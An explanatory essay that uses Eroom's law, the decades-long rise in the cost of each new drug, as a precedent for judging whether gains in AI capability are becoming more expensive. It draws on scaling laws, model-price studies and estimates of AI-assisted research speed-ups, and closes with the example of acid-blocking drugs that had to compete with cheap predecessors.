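# Eroom's law in drug research as a precedent for the rising cost of AI progress

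## What Eroom's law measures

Eroom's law is the observation that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research and development (R&D) spending, adjusted for inflation, halved about every nine years from 1950 to 2010. Jack Scannell, Alex Blanckley, Helen Boldon and Brian Warrington named it in a 2012 paper, *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency*. "Eroom" is "Moore" spelled backwards, because the trend is the reverse of Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years. By 2010 a new drug cost roughly a hundred times as much to develop as in 1950, although the tools for finding drugs had improved enormously.

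AI companies' spending on each new generation of models is growing fast. Drug research is a well-documented possible precedent, because its cost per result rose for decades while its tools improved. Whether AI will follow depends on why drugs became more expensive to develop, and answering that requires knowing exactly what the 2012 paper counted. Eroom's law describes a rise in the cost of each new drug, not a fall in the number of drugs companies found.

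### From the laboratory to approval

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is the US agency that decides whether a company may sell a drug in the country. The United States is by far the largest drug market, so companies eventually submit most new drugs to the FDA, and the number it approves is a fair measure of the whole industry's output.

The FDA's *For Patients* divides the development of a drug into five steps. Scientists first look in the laboratory for a substance that acts on a disease. They test it on cells and animals to answer basic questions about safety. Trials in people follow, then the FDA's review of the evidence, and finally a watch for problems once the drug is on sale. Before the first human trial the company must send the FDA its animal results, manufacturing details and trial plans, and the agency has 30 days to respond. The trials themselves run in three phases, for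 which the FDA's *Step 3* gives typical sizes and pass rates:

| Phase | Participants | Length | Main purpose | Share of drugs that move on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I | 20 to 100 healthy volunteers or patients | Several months | Safety and dose | About 70% |
| II | Up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | First evidence of effect, side effects | About 33% |
| III | 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | Effect in large groups, rarer side effects | 25–30% |

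Multiplied together, these rates imply that only 6 or 7 of every 100 drugs that enter Phase I complete Phase III. The US Congressional Budget Office's 2021 study *Research and Development in the Pharmaceutical Industry* reports that about 12 in 100 win approval, with recent estimates between 10 and 14. The 12 is probably the better guide, because the Budget Office drew on published estimates while the FDA page gives round numbers for a general reader. On either figure, around nine in ten drugs that reach human testing fail, and the money spent on them is part of the cost of the one that succeeds. Drug development often takes a decade or more.

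### The ratio and its arithmetic

Scannell and his co-authors divided one annual figure by another. The numerator is the number of new drugs the FDA approved that year, meaning drugs whose active ingredient it had never approved before. This count includes small molecules, which chemists synthesise, and biologics such as antibodies, which manufacturers grow in living cells. It excludes new doses, formulations and uses of old drugs. In 2025, only 46 of the 123 products that the agency's main drug centre approved were novel, according to the FDA's *Advancing Health Through Innovation* (2026).

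The denominator is the industry's R&D spending, which the paper took largely from the annual survey by the Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA), the trade association of the big drug companies. The paper converted each year's spending to constant dollars so that ordinary inflation could not produce the trend. The total covers failed projects as well as successful ones, so spending doesn't have to be assigned to individual drugs.

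Dividing each year's drug approvals by the same year's spending hardly affects the trend, even though a drug approved this year was paid for over many earlier years. If spending grows 8% a year, spending in any year is about 2.2 times what it was ten years earlier. Using the earlier figure therefore raises the whole curve by a factor of 2.2 and leaves its slope on a log scale unchanged. The 2012 paper tried a five-year delay and found much the same pattern.

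If the ratio halves every nine years, it halves 60 ÷ 9 = 6.7 times in sixty years and falls by a factor of 2^(60/9), or about 102, hence the hundredfold fall. The paper reports a fall of about 80-fold, which is 2 to the power 6.3, or one halving every 9.5 years. That is consistent with "roughly every nine years". The inverse of the ratio is dollars per new drug, which doubles whenever the ratio halves. Doubling in nine years means growing by 2^(1/9) − 1, or 8.0%, a year above inflation. Doubling in 9.5 years means growing by 7.6% a year.

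According to the Congressional Budget Office, PhRMA members spent about $38 billion on R&D in 2000 (in 2019 dollars), and the FDA approved about 24 new drugs a year in the decade that followed. That is about 0.6 drugs per billion dollars, or $1.6 billion per drug. Projecting backwards from there, with a halving every nine years, gives about 30 drugs per billion dollars in 1950, or about $34 million per drug.

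The ratio fell almost entirely because spending rose, while approvals barely changed over the period. From 1950 to 2008 the FDA approved 1,222 new drugs, an average of 21 a year, and in 2008 it approved 21. Scannell's later essay for the OECD, *Eroom’s Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, describes approvals as bouncing around between 20 and 30 a year until about 2010, when the ratio stopped falling. Approvals did jump above 50 in 1996, after the FDA began to collect fees from companies and cleared a backlog of applications, but then they fell back. PhRMA members' real spending rose from about $5 billion in 1980 to $38 billion in 2000, or nearly 11% a year. That is faster than the 8% a year of Eroom's law, but approvals also drifted upwards for much of that time, so the cost per drug rose more slowly than spending.

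Eroom's law describes rising cost. Drug output stayed flat, so the hundredfold fall in drugs per dollar came from a hundredfold rise in spending.

### Better tools and dearer drugs

Rising costs alone would not have earned the law its name. The 2012 paper set the falling ratio beside the record of the industry's tools:

- Combinatorial chemistry, a way of making many related molecules in parallel, raised the number of drug-like molecules that one chemist could make in a year by perhaps 800 times during the 1980s and 1990s.
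- DNA sequencing, which helps researchers find proteins for drugs to act on, became more than a billion times faster after the first genome sequences of the 1970s.
- X-ray crystallography, which reveals the three-dimensional shape of a protein, came to need at least a thousand times fewer hours of labour per structure than fifty years before.
- High-throughput screening, in which robots test large collections of compounds against a protein, cut the cost of such tests tenfold from the mid-1990s.

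Anyone who believed that one of these steps was holding drug research back should have expected drugs to get cheaper. A step can become almost free without changing the total much, of course. If screening accounts for 5% of the cost of a drug, then abolishing its cost saves 5%. But that only explains why the gains were small. It does not explain a hundredfold loss, for which something else must have grown dearer, or the candidates going into trials must have got worse, or each success must have come to require more. Scannell and his co-authors proposed four causes:

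- The better-than-the-Beatles problem: new drugs must outdo effective older drugs that remain available cheaply.
- The cautious-regulator problem: regulators tolerate less risk over time, which raises the cost of each approval.
- The throw-money-at-it tendency: companies add staff and budget to research without a matching rise in output.
- The "basic research–brute force bias", or brute-force bias: companies overestimate how far basic molecular science and mass screening raise a drug's chance of working in people.

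The list leaves out the explanation most people think of first, the low-hanging-fruit problem, which is that researchers make the easiest discoveries early and leave the harder ones. Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, object that this explanation risks being circular. If the only evidence that the remaining discoveries are harder is that research has become less efficient, then their difficulty cannot explain the inefficiency. They add that a good drug on the market makes an undiscovered rival less valuable without making it any harder to discover. The theory may still be true, but its supporters need a measure of difficulty other than research efficiency itself, and so will anyone who says that AI research has used up its easy ideas.

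### Weak points of the measure

An approval is an odd unit of output because a drug that cures a common disease counts the same as a slightly more convenient version of an existing treatment, as long as that version's active ingredient is new. The Congressional Budget Office calls approval counts a readily available but imperfect measure because they don't reflect how much better a drug is than the alternatives or how many patients it might help. Scannell points to the extreme spread in value between the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, which let billions of people return to normal life, and most new drugs, which bring marginal gains and little revenue.

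Light and Lexchin go further in *Pharmaceutical research and development*, a 2012 BMJ article. They call the industry's "innovation crisis" a myth, since approvals had merely returned to their long-term average, and argue that the real problem is what companies choose to develop. Of 218 drugs that the FDA approved from 1978 to 1989, reviewers judged only 34, or 16%, to be important therapeutic gains. Independent reviews since the mid-1990s have found that 85 to 90% of new drugs offer patients few or no clinical advantages. This is a serious criticism of the industry, but it does little to weaken Eroom's law. If the share of important drugs stayed at about one in eight from the late 1970s on, then important drugs per billion dollars fell about as fast as all drugs per billion dollars. The figures don't cover the 1950s and 1960s, and if a larger share of new drugs was important then, important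 drugs per billion dollars have fallen faster than Eroom's law indicates.

Light and Lexchin also dispute the cost of developing a drug, which the industry's preferred estimate then put at $1.3 billion. They point out that half of that is profit the company might have made by investing the money elsewhere, that tax relief covers half of the remainder, and that the sample came from the most expensive fifth of drugs. Their own average is about $90 million. The first and last objections don't apply to the Eroom ratio, which includes no forgone profit and doesn't rely on a sample of drugs. Tax relief shifts some of the cost to taxpayers without reducing the resources the research uses. Their figure is also hard to reconcile with total R&D spending. Even if it is doubled to reverse the tax relief, 24 drugs a year would cost little more than $4 billion, about a ninth of what PhRMA members reported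 for 2000. Some reported R&D spending does go to other things, but they would have to account for nearly all of it to explain the gap.

The spending data have problems of their own. They come from PhRMA, a trade association that has an interest in showing how much its members spend on research, and they cover only those members, while the approvals count includes drugs from all companies. The Congressional Budget Office puts the members' share at 75 to 85% of the industry total in the years since 2008, so total spending was 18 to 33% higher than PhRMA's figures. Other errors overstate the spending on new drugs. Members count trials run after approval and work on new versions of old drugs as R&D, though neither can add to the count of new drugs approved. The choice of survey also affects how fast the cost per drug appears to rise. From 1980 to the early 2000s, real spending grew about 8% a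 year in PhRMA's figures and about 5% in those of the National Science Foundation, which left out research abroad and trials after approval. If approvals are flat, the cost per drug doubles in nine years at 8% growth and in 14 years at 5%.

The inflation adjustment also depends on the choice of price index. A general index corrects for increases in everyday prices, such as those of bread and rent. If chemists' wages and laboratory equipment prices rise faster than that, the adjusted cost of a drug goes up even when the same number of chemists find the same number of drugs. This may explain part of the 8% annual increase.

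Since a 1962 law, companies have had to prove to the FDA that a drug is effective as well as safe, so an approval today comes with much more evidence than one from 1960. Scannell concedes that many productivity measures treat the two as the same. Some of the extra money bought knowledge that patients and doctors value. The number of approvals from 1951 to 1962 is also uncertain. Figures given to Congress in 1974 put it at 360, whereas the FDA's later records list 227. A curve that used the 1974 count would start about 60% higher.

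These errors are of about a third or a half, while the fall is 80-fold or more. They could easily change the halving time by a year or two, and the survey problem perhaps by more, but they could not reverse the trend. The exception is the changed meaning of an approval, whose effect nobody has quantified and could be large. Measures that do not count approvals also show a decline, but from a later date. Scannell reports that returns on the capital of US drug and biotechnology companies have fallen since about 2000. Before that, growing profits hid the rising cost of research.

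### Spending, cost and pace

A simple identity connects the quantities:

gains per year = spending per year ÷ cost per gain

For drugs, a gain is one approval. The number of gains per year grows at roughly the growth rate of spending minus the growth rate of the cost per gain. Over the long run, drug companies' real spending and the cost of a drug both rose by about 8% a year, so the number of approvals per year stayed level. A rising cost per gain therefore does not have to slow a field down, as long as spending rises with it. If spending had stayed at its 1950 level while the cost of a drug kept rising at that rate, approvals would have fallen from 20 a year to one every five years by 2010.

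The identity does not show whether higher spending is a cause or a result of the higher cost per gain. Cost per gain is spending divided by gains, so it averages over good projects and bad. If companies spend more on poor projects because sales are growing rapidly, the average rises even though no discovery has become harder. In that case, frozen budgets would have held the cost down, and the one-drug-in-five-years scenario would not have happened. The "throw money at it" tendency is a claim of this kind.

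Applying the identity to AI means replacing drug approvals with capability gains. A capability gain is a stated improvement in what the best models can do, measured on a named scale, such as a score on a benchmark (a standard set of tasks). People use the word "cost" for two things that move in opposite directions. The cost of a fixed level is what it takes to reach or run a capability that already exists, while the cost of the next gain is what it takes to push the best capability one step further.

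In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) measured something close to both. They took benchmarks of difficult science questions, competition mathematics and software repair, and calculated the cost of running each model on each one by multiplying the amount of text the model read and wrote by its price. They then fitted the logarithm of that cost to the model's score and the date to isolate the change in price at a constant score. Among the models that offered the best score for their price, the cost of a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year between April 2024 and November 2025. At that rate, a level of performance that cost $1,000 to run would cost between $10 and $40 two years later. Over the same period, the cost of running frontier models, the most capable of their day, rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year because the models became larger and wrote much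 longer reasoning before answering. On the science questions, about half of the improvement over time was associated with higher running costs.

Only the cost of the next gain in AI performance resembles the cost that Eroom's law measures. The cost of a fixed level of performance is more like the price of an existing drug, which often drops to about a tenth once the patent expires and other companies sell copies. Cheap copies of old drugs are not evidence against Eroom's law, and similarly, cheap access to last year's AI performance is not evidence that the next improvement will be cheap. This parallel is inferred from two separate literatures, and it is inexact on the AI side because Gundlach and colleagues priced the running of finished models. The cost of the next gain also includes the salaries, failed experiments and computing that go into making the models, just as the Eroom ratio includes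 the cost of the nine in ten drugs that fail in trials.

AI also lacks a unit as definite as an FDA approval, so whether progress appears to be getting more expensive can depend on the scale used. Suppose one model raises a benchmark score from 50% to 60%, and its successor raises a score from 90% to 95% at the same cost. In percentage points, the second gain is half as large, so the cost per point has doubled. Because scores cannot pass 100%, Gundlach and colleagues convert them to log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers. On that scale, the first gain is 0.41 and the second is 0.75, so the cost per unit has fallen by almost half.

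## What gains in AI capability have cost

AI has no counterpart to the Eroom ratio, because there is no agreed unit of output and AI companies rarely publish what an advance cost them. The evidence is a study of the prices of finished models, a set of scaling laws that relate computing to error, and several measurements of how fast models improve. Where these figures allow gains to be compared with their cost, the cost of the next gain has mostly risen, and far faster than the 8% a year in drug research. However, the result can reverse depending on the scale used to measure capability, and AI, unlike drugs, now does part of the research that improves it.

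### Falling prices and rising bills

The price study by Gundlach and colleagues covered April 2024 to November 2025. It took prices from archived copies of the comparison site Artificial Analysis, using the cheapest provider on each date. The research group Epoch AI supplied each model's benchmark scores and the number of tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) it used on each benchmark. The main estimates cover only best-value models, those that no earlier model beat on both score and price.

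| Benchmark | Best-value models | Yearly fall in price at a fixed score | 90% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | All | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Open-weight | 4.6-fold | 2.2 to 9.6 |
| OTIS Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | All | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| OTIS Mock AIME | Open-weight | 4.7-fold | 1.9 to 11.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | All | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 |

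The software figure rests on 13 data points, and its interval is wide enough to include a price rise.

Competition between sellers, cheaper chips and better algorithms all lower these prices. The study separates these causes using open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Sellers of the same open-weight model offer nearly identical goods, so their prices should stay close to the cost of the chips. Those prices fell about 4.6-fold a year. Chips of a given performance became about 30% cheaper each year, which accounts for a factor of about 1.43 (1 ÷ 0.7). Dividing 4.6 by 1.43 leaves a fall of roughly 3.2-fold a year, which the study attributes to algorithms. "Algorithms" here means everything besides hardware and profit margins, including better training data and small models that learn by imitating large ones.

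The threefold figure holds only for best-value models. Across all open-weight models in the data, the price of a given science score fell just 1.2-fold a year, less than falling chip prices alone would explain. Gundlach and colleagues suspect that many developers were pursuing other goals, such as speed. Prices also fell fastest for recent capabilities, by 31-fold a year in the highest band of science scores compared with 1.7-fold in the lowest.

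The price of a fixed score can fall like this while the cost of running the record-holding model rises 3- to 18-fold a year. In the researchers' example, the price of running a model falls tenfold while a 1% improvement requires running it a hundred times as much, so the cost of the record score rises tenfold. In their regression on the science questions, ten times the running cost was associated with a rise of about 1.3 in log-odds among best-value models at any one date, enough to lift a score from 50% to 79%. Another tenfold increase would lift it only to 93%. Waiting a year at constant cost added about 0.7 in log-odds, enough to lift a score from 50% to 66%.

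These figures are enough for something close to an Eroom calculation. The record score on the science questions rose by about 1.0 in log-odds a year, equivalent to a rise from 50% to 73%, or from 73% to 88%. If running costs at the record rose at least threefold a year, each such step at least tripled the running cost. A cost that triples every year doubles in under eight months, compared with nine years for drugs. The calculation is fragile because the science trend is based on only seven record-holding models, and each of the other trends on only five. It also leaves out development costs, though these are linked to running costs because developers now train models partly through reinforcement learning, in which the models attempt enormous numbers of problems.

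There is disagreement over how much recent progress depends on heavy spending on inference, the running of a finished model. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues in *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* that most of it probably does not. A reader's comment there suggests comparing how fast running costs double with how fast the length of tasks that models can complete doubles. If costs grow more slowly than task length, an hour's worth of work becomes cheaper even while the bill for the best model rises.

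### Diminishing returns in the scaling laws

Paying a multiple for each equal step is an older pattern than the price study. Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a huge body of text, a stage called pretraining. The model's loss measures how badly it predicts: it is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of many sizes and found that loss falls as a power of the computing used:

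loss ∝ computing^(−0.05)

With that exponent, halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2^20, or about a million, times the computing. Cutting it by 10% takes about 8 times as much, and cutting it by a further 10% takes nearly 70 times the original amount. Equal proportional reductions in loss require exponentially more computing even if the recipe stays the same and discoveries get no harder to make, so anyone who spent the same sum each year would soon see almost no improvement.

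How much extra computing it takes to halve a language model's loss depends on how one treats the part of the loss that no model can remove. Text is partly unpredictable, so even a perfect predictor would make errors. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) fitted a curve that treats this part as a floor. On their figures, the loss above the floor falls roughly as the 0.15 power of computing, so halving it takes about 90 times the computing, which is still a large increase but far less than a million-fold.

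The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) that people had admired the regularity of these curves and overlooked how shallow they are. Under the 2020 law, the computing required grows as the twentieth power of the accuracy wanted, and computer scientists would normally consider a method that scales this way impractical. On this reading, much of AI's success reflects investors' willingness to multiply the inputs.

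The usual reply is that the 2020 paper's curves showed diminishing returns, so developers expected them, budgeted for them and could afford each step. This describes the past well but is less useful for predicting whether developers can afford the next steps. Three tenfold increases take a $100,000 training run to $100 million, which a large firm can pay, and three more take it to $100 billion.

A better reply to Ord's argument is that small reductions in loss have gone with very large changes in what models can do. OpenAI measured its models' loss on a fixed set of its own code. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of the results, including about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. The total fall was 23%. Under the 2020 scaling law, a fall of that size would take about 200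 times the computing, though this is only a rough guide because the law's exponent comes from different text. Ord is right about how much computing it takes to lower loss, but whether the result justifies 200 times the computing depends on what the mathematics is worth.

Better algorithms also reduce the computing needed to reach a given performance. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that this requirement had halved about every eight months since 2012. That is a factor of 2.8 a year, close to the threefold figure in the price study. Such estimates are uncertain, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change certain ones by almost a factor of ten. It adds that better data may account for most of the progress, and that much of the measured gain may come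 from a few innovations that help more at larger scale. If the gains do depend on scale, developers have to buy more computing to get the full benefit of a better algorithm, and algorithmic progress offsets rising costs less than it appears to.

### Steady progress from growing inputs

Economists' standard way to detect such costs is to measure research productivity, the growth rate of some output divided by the number of researchers who produce it. Bloom, Jones and colleagues applied this measure to Moore's law in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They found that the industry kept transistor counts doubling on schedule by hiring more researchers, and that doing so took about 18 times as many as in the early 1970s.

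In a 2020 Cambridge dissertation, *Are Models Getting Harder to Find?*, Tamay Besiroglu applied the method to 93 machine-learning benchmarks and found that the returns to additional research effort were falling in AI too. The result is now mainly of historical interest because it describes a field in which teams built separate models for separate tasks, before general-purpose language models took over most of them. Benchmark scores also stop at 100%, so progress on an old benchmark slows near the top whether or not research has become harder.

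Progress has since sped up. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines scores from 37 benchmarks into one scale, so it isn't limited by the ceiling of any single test. The best score rose from 144.6 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 to 158.6 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026, a rate of about 15 points a year. The trend had steepened in 2024, around the time that developers introduced reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that speed-up in three of four measures. The exception was an index built from WeirdML, a benchmark that gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. This is possibly because developers had not aimed their reinforcement learning at such tasks, so part of the acceleration may reflect where they directed their effort.

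The index measures pace, so calculating a cost per point also requires a figure for spending. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the cost of training the most computing-intensive models had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. If that growth continued into 2025 and 2026 while the index rose by a steady 15 points a year, the training cost of each point also grew 2.4-fold a year. It therefore doubled every nine and a half months, whereas drug costs took about nine years to double. A doubling of the pace, like the one in 2024, would offset less than ten months of that growth in spending.

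The choice of scale can reverse this result. METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, reported in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) that the length of the software tasks models could complete, measured by the time a skilled person needs for them, had doubled about every seven months since 2019. That is a 3.3-fold rise each year, while training costs grow 2.4-fold. The training cost of each additional hour of task length therefore falls by about 27% a year, even though the cost of each additional index point rises for the same models, as in Eroom's law.

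Drug researchers mostly avoid the problem of choosing a scale for progress because they can count approvals, and twenty approvals are twice as many as ten. Measuring AI progress requires deciding whether going from one-hour to two-hour tasks is as large a gain as going from ten-hour to twenty-hour tasks. If the two gains are equal, each gain has rapidly become more expensive, but if the second counts ten times as much, gains have become cheaper. The economic value of longer tasks would be a reasonable basis for deciding, but neither scale measures it.

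### The speed-up of 2026

Two sets of company data from late 2026 suggest that progress has accelerated again. The first comes from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. METR staff spent eleven weeks there between August and October, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal figures on benchmarks, computing and staffing. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Capabilities Index had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the rate from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

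With models from all developers included, the estimate drops to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. The index also consists of well-specified tasks with checkable answers. METR had seen a good deal of other evidence, but according to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of what the evaluators found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Outside readers can therefore check the 1.9 estimate far better than METR's broader judgement.

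*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident the acceleration at Anthropic did not come from faster growth in training computing. METR tentatively credited about 80% of the current speed-up to AI's help with the research. Neither finding shows that gains became cheaper. Training computing was already growing before October 2025, and if it kept growing at the old rate, Anthropic was still spending more each year. Doubling the pace of progress lowers the cost per gain only if total research spending less than doubled between the two periods, and METR's public figures do not include that total.

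In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of comments begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist doubts that AI's help caused the change at all. Progress in OpenAI's models sped up about twofold in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Progress in Anthropic's models did not speed up then, but did by a similar factor in late 2025. The simplest explanation may be that large-scale reinforcement learning reached Anthropic a year later. This fits the public scores well and would make the speed-up a one-off for each company. METR itself thought that factors other than AI probably mattered in late 2025, so the disagreement is mostly about why the faster pace has lasted, and the evidence on that is redacted.

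The second set of data comes from OpenAI. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers compare their models by perplexity, another way of stating the loss, and published OpenAI's own record as a start. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), leaving out one internal model. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

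The scaling laws imply that equal reductions in loss should become steadily harder, so a sevenfold acceleration is remarkable. But some of the contrast may come from an unusually slow middle period. The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was already about 0.08. The fitted line falls by roughly the same amount over the entire period to February 2026, so the models in between can have added little. A company that spent those years on smaller and cheaper base models and then returned to large ones would produce a similar bend without any change in the difficulty of research. Distinguishing this from a real breakthrough would require dividing each fall in loss by the increase in training compute behind it, which can't be determined from the loss figures alone.

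Loss also misses a large part of capability, because developers keep training models after pretraining. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* compares open-weight reasoning models whose base models had the same perplexity. Their Capabilities Index scores still rose about half as fast as the best open-weight scores overall (95% interval 35% to 75%). If the same holds for OpenAI's models, a sevenfold faster fall in loss means considerably less than sevenfold faster progress.

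### AI that does AI research

An AI model that writes code, designs experiments and reads results can help build its successor, whereas a new statin does not help chemists find the next one. Each gain in AI may therefore lower the cost of later gains. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) argue that this feedback could more than offset diminishing returns once AI systems carry out the research, even if the supply of chips stays fixed.

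Eth and Davidson's argument depends on r, the number of times that software doubles in efficiency when the total research effort so far doubles. Diminishing returns lower r. But when AI does the research, a doubling of efficiency also lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. If r is 1.2, each doubling takes 11% less time than the last and progress accelerates. If r is 0.8, each takes 19% more time and progress slows, though it does not stop. If r is exactly 1, the two effects cancel and each doubling takes as long as the last. Eth and Davidson think the evidence from past software improvement favours a value above 1, but there is little data, and a modest error in r is enough to change the conclusion.

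The feedback loop hardly exists in drug research. Better tools speed up laboratory work, but an approved drug can't do research. With a fixed number of researchers and diminishing returns, each success takes longer than the last at any finite value of r.

Sceptics doubt that researchers are what AI progress lacks. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives their two main reasons: new algorithms may become harder to find, and software improvement may depend on physical resources such as computing, which companies cannot expand as quickly. An idea for a better model is worth little until someone has trained a model with it. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt to express this:

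software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research computing^0.45

If research computing stays fixed and only labour grows with software, the feedback weakens, and the value of r needed for accelerating progress rises from 1 to 1 ÷ 0.55, or about 1.8. Believers in the feedback loop can answer that better algorithms also reduce the computing each experiment needs. If they do so in full proportion, the threshold returns to 1. Epoch AI's point about scale counts against this answer, because researchers have to use large training runs to test innovations whose benefits appear only at that scale.

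Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from the doubling in Anthropic's figures to the labour it requires. Capability depends on both training computing and methods, so if computing grows at its old rate, methods have to improve perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast. If labour and experiment computing matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of that, or 4- to 9-fold. Because faster research uses up the easier ideas sooner, the multiple must keep growing to hold the new pace. Cotra's best guess is about 10, close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic staff informally reported. In Thomas Kwa's July note for METR (2026), researchers need to be only 3.5 times as productive to double overall research output. Greenblatt's formula gives the same result with computing held fixed, since 3.5^0.55 is about 2. Cotra's figure is higher mainly because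 it also accounts for training computing and the depletion of ideas.

A tenfold better tool that makes results come only twice as fast resembles the pattern in drug research, where chemists came to make hundreds of times as many molecules without finding more drugs. This comparison is an inference from Cotra's numbers. It is inexact because the pace of AI progress doubled, by METR's estimate, while drug approvals stayed flat.

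Whether the doubling reduced the computing needed for each gain depends on how much research computing grew. Under Greenblatt's formula, a company can double its software progress by increasing labour 3.5-fold and keeping research computing constant, which halves the computing needed for each gain, or by doubling both, which leaves it unchanged. Tadepalli thinks Anthropic did something closer to the second, because faster researchers make additional computing more valuable and a sensible company would buy it. Counting that purchase separately brings AI's share of the acceleration below half, compared with METR's 80%. This argument relies on what Anthropic had reason to do, and data on the company's actual research computing would settle the question.

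Todd points out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration* that the price of computing should rise if algorithms improve rapidly relative to the supply of chips, because each chip would do more valuable work. Part of the savings from better software would then go to the owners of chips, and a developer could need fewer calculations for the next gain in capability while paying more for each one.

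METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration for now, according to Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement). This is the most direct evidence so far against an early AI version of Eroom's law, but Anthropic redacted the underlying analysis of bottlenecks.

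## Ulcer and cholesterol drugs that had to beat cheap, effective predecessors

Successful research can make later research less rewarding. Scannell and his co-authors called this the better-than-the-Beatles problem. They imagined a music market in which listeners never tired of old songs and could get every Beatles record for free. A new band would then have to be better than the Beatles to earn a living. Old drugs likewise work as well as they ever did, and once their patents expire, other companies sell the same molecules as cheap generics.

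In the later OECD essay, Scannell calls the growing stock of generics arguably the most important reason for the fall in drug innovation. Generics made up about a third of US prescriptions in 1994 and make up over 90% today, partly because health systems increasingly try them first. Companies had launched nearly all of today's antibiotics by 1970 and nearly all of today's antidepressants by the early 1990s.

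Cheap older AI models could do the same to the market for new ones. How much that would matter depends on whether good predecessors only cut the reward for a new product or also make it more expensive to develop. In drug research they did both, to degrees that varied by disease.

### A better acid blocker with a small market

Ulcers are sores in the stomach or upper intestine that acid keeps from healing. Until the 1970s surgeons often treated them by removing part of the stomach or cutting the nerves that stimulate it. Cimetidine, which went on sale in Britain in 1976, made most of those operations unnecessary. It is an H2 blocker, a drug that stops the chemical signal histamine from switching on acid-making cells. Proton pump inhibitors followed in the late 1980s, beginning with omeprazole. They disable the molecular pump that pushes acid into the stomach, and they suppress acid more strongly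 than H2 blockers do. Doctors learned in those years that a bacterium causes most ulcers, and that a short course of antibiotics with an acid suppressor usually cures them.

Potassium-competitive acid blockers act on the same pump by occupying the site where potassium would attach. They take effect faster than proton pump inhibitors, which need several days to reach full strength. The German company Altana tested one of them, soraprazan, in patients in the 2000s but never brought it to market. Soraprazan would probably have been an enormous success in 1975, but by the time Altana tested it, omeprazole had lost its US patent protection and Americans could buy it without a prescription.

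In a trial of about 1,500 people, AstraZeneca's AZD0865, from the same class, healed acid damage at rates that would have looked excellent on their own but were no better than those of the company's existing proton pump inhibitor. The drug also raised liver enzymes in some patients, so competition wasn't the only obstacle.

The Japanese company Takeda eventually launched a drug in this class, vonoprazan, in Japan in 2015, and it became one of the company's best-selling products there. Phathom Pharmaceuticals took on the US rights and ran a Phase III trial in erosive reflux disease, in which stomach acid damages the gullet. The trial enrolled 1,024 people, according to Endpoints News' *Phathom notches FDA approval for Voquezna to treat erosive GERD*. After eight weeks the damage had healed in 93% of patients on vonoprazan and 85% of those on lansoprazole, a proton pump inhibitor. The FDA approved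 vonoprazan for this disease in November 2023, and Phathom Pharmaceuticals (2023) described it as the first major innovation in that US market in over 30 years.

A drug with an advantage of eight percentage points is hard to sell against pills that cost pennies. Phathom Pharmaceuticals' *Form 8-K* (2026) reports revenue of $74.3 million for the second quarter of 2026, up 88% from a year earlier. But insurance covered only about 64% of the prescriptions that pharmacies filled, and the company expects discounts to take 55 to 59% of its gross sales. In July it cut its revenue forecast for the year to between $310 million and $325 million, compared with the roughly $6 billion that omeprazole earned in 2000.

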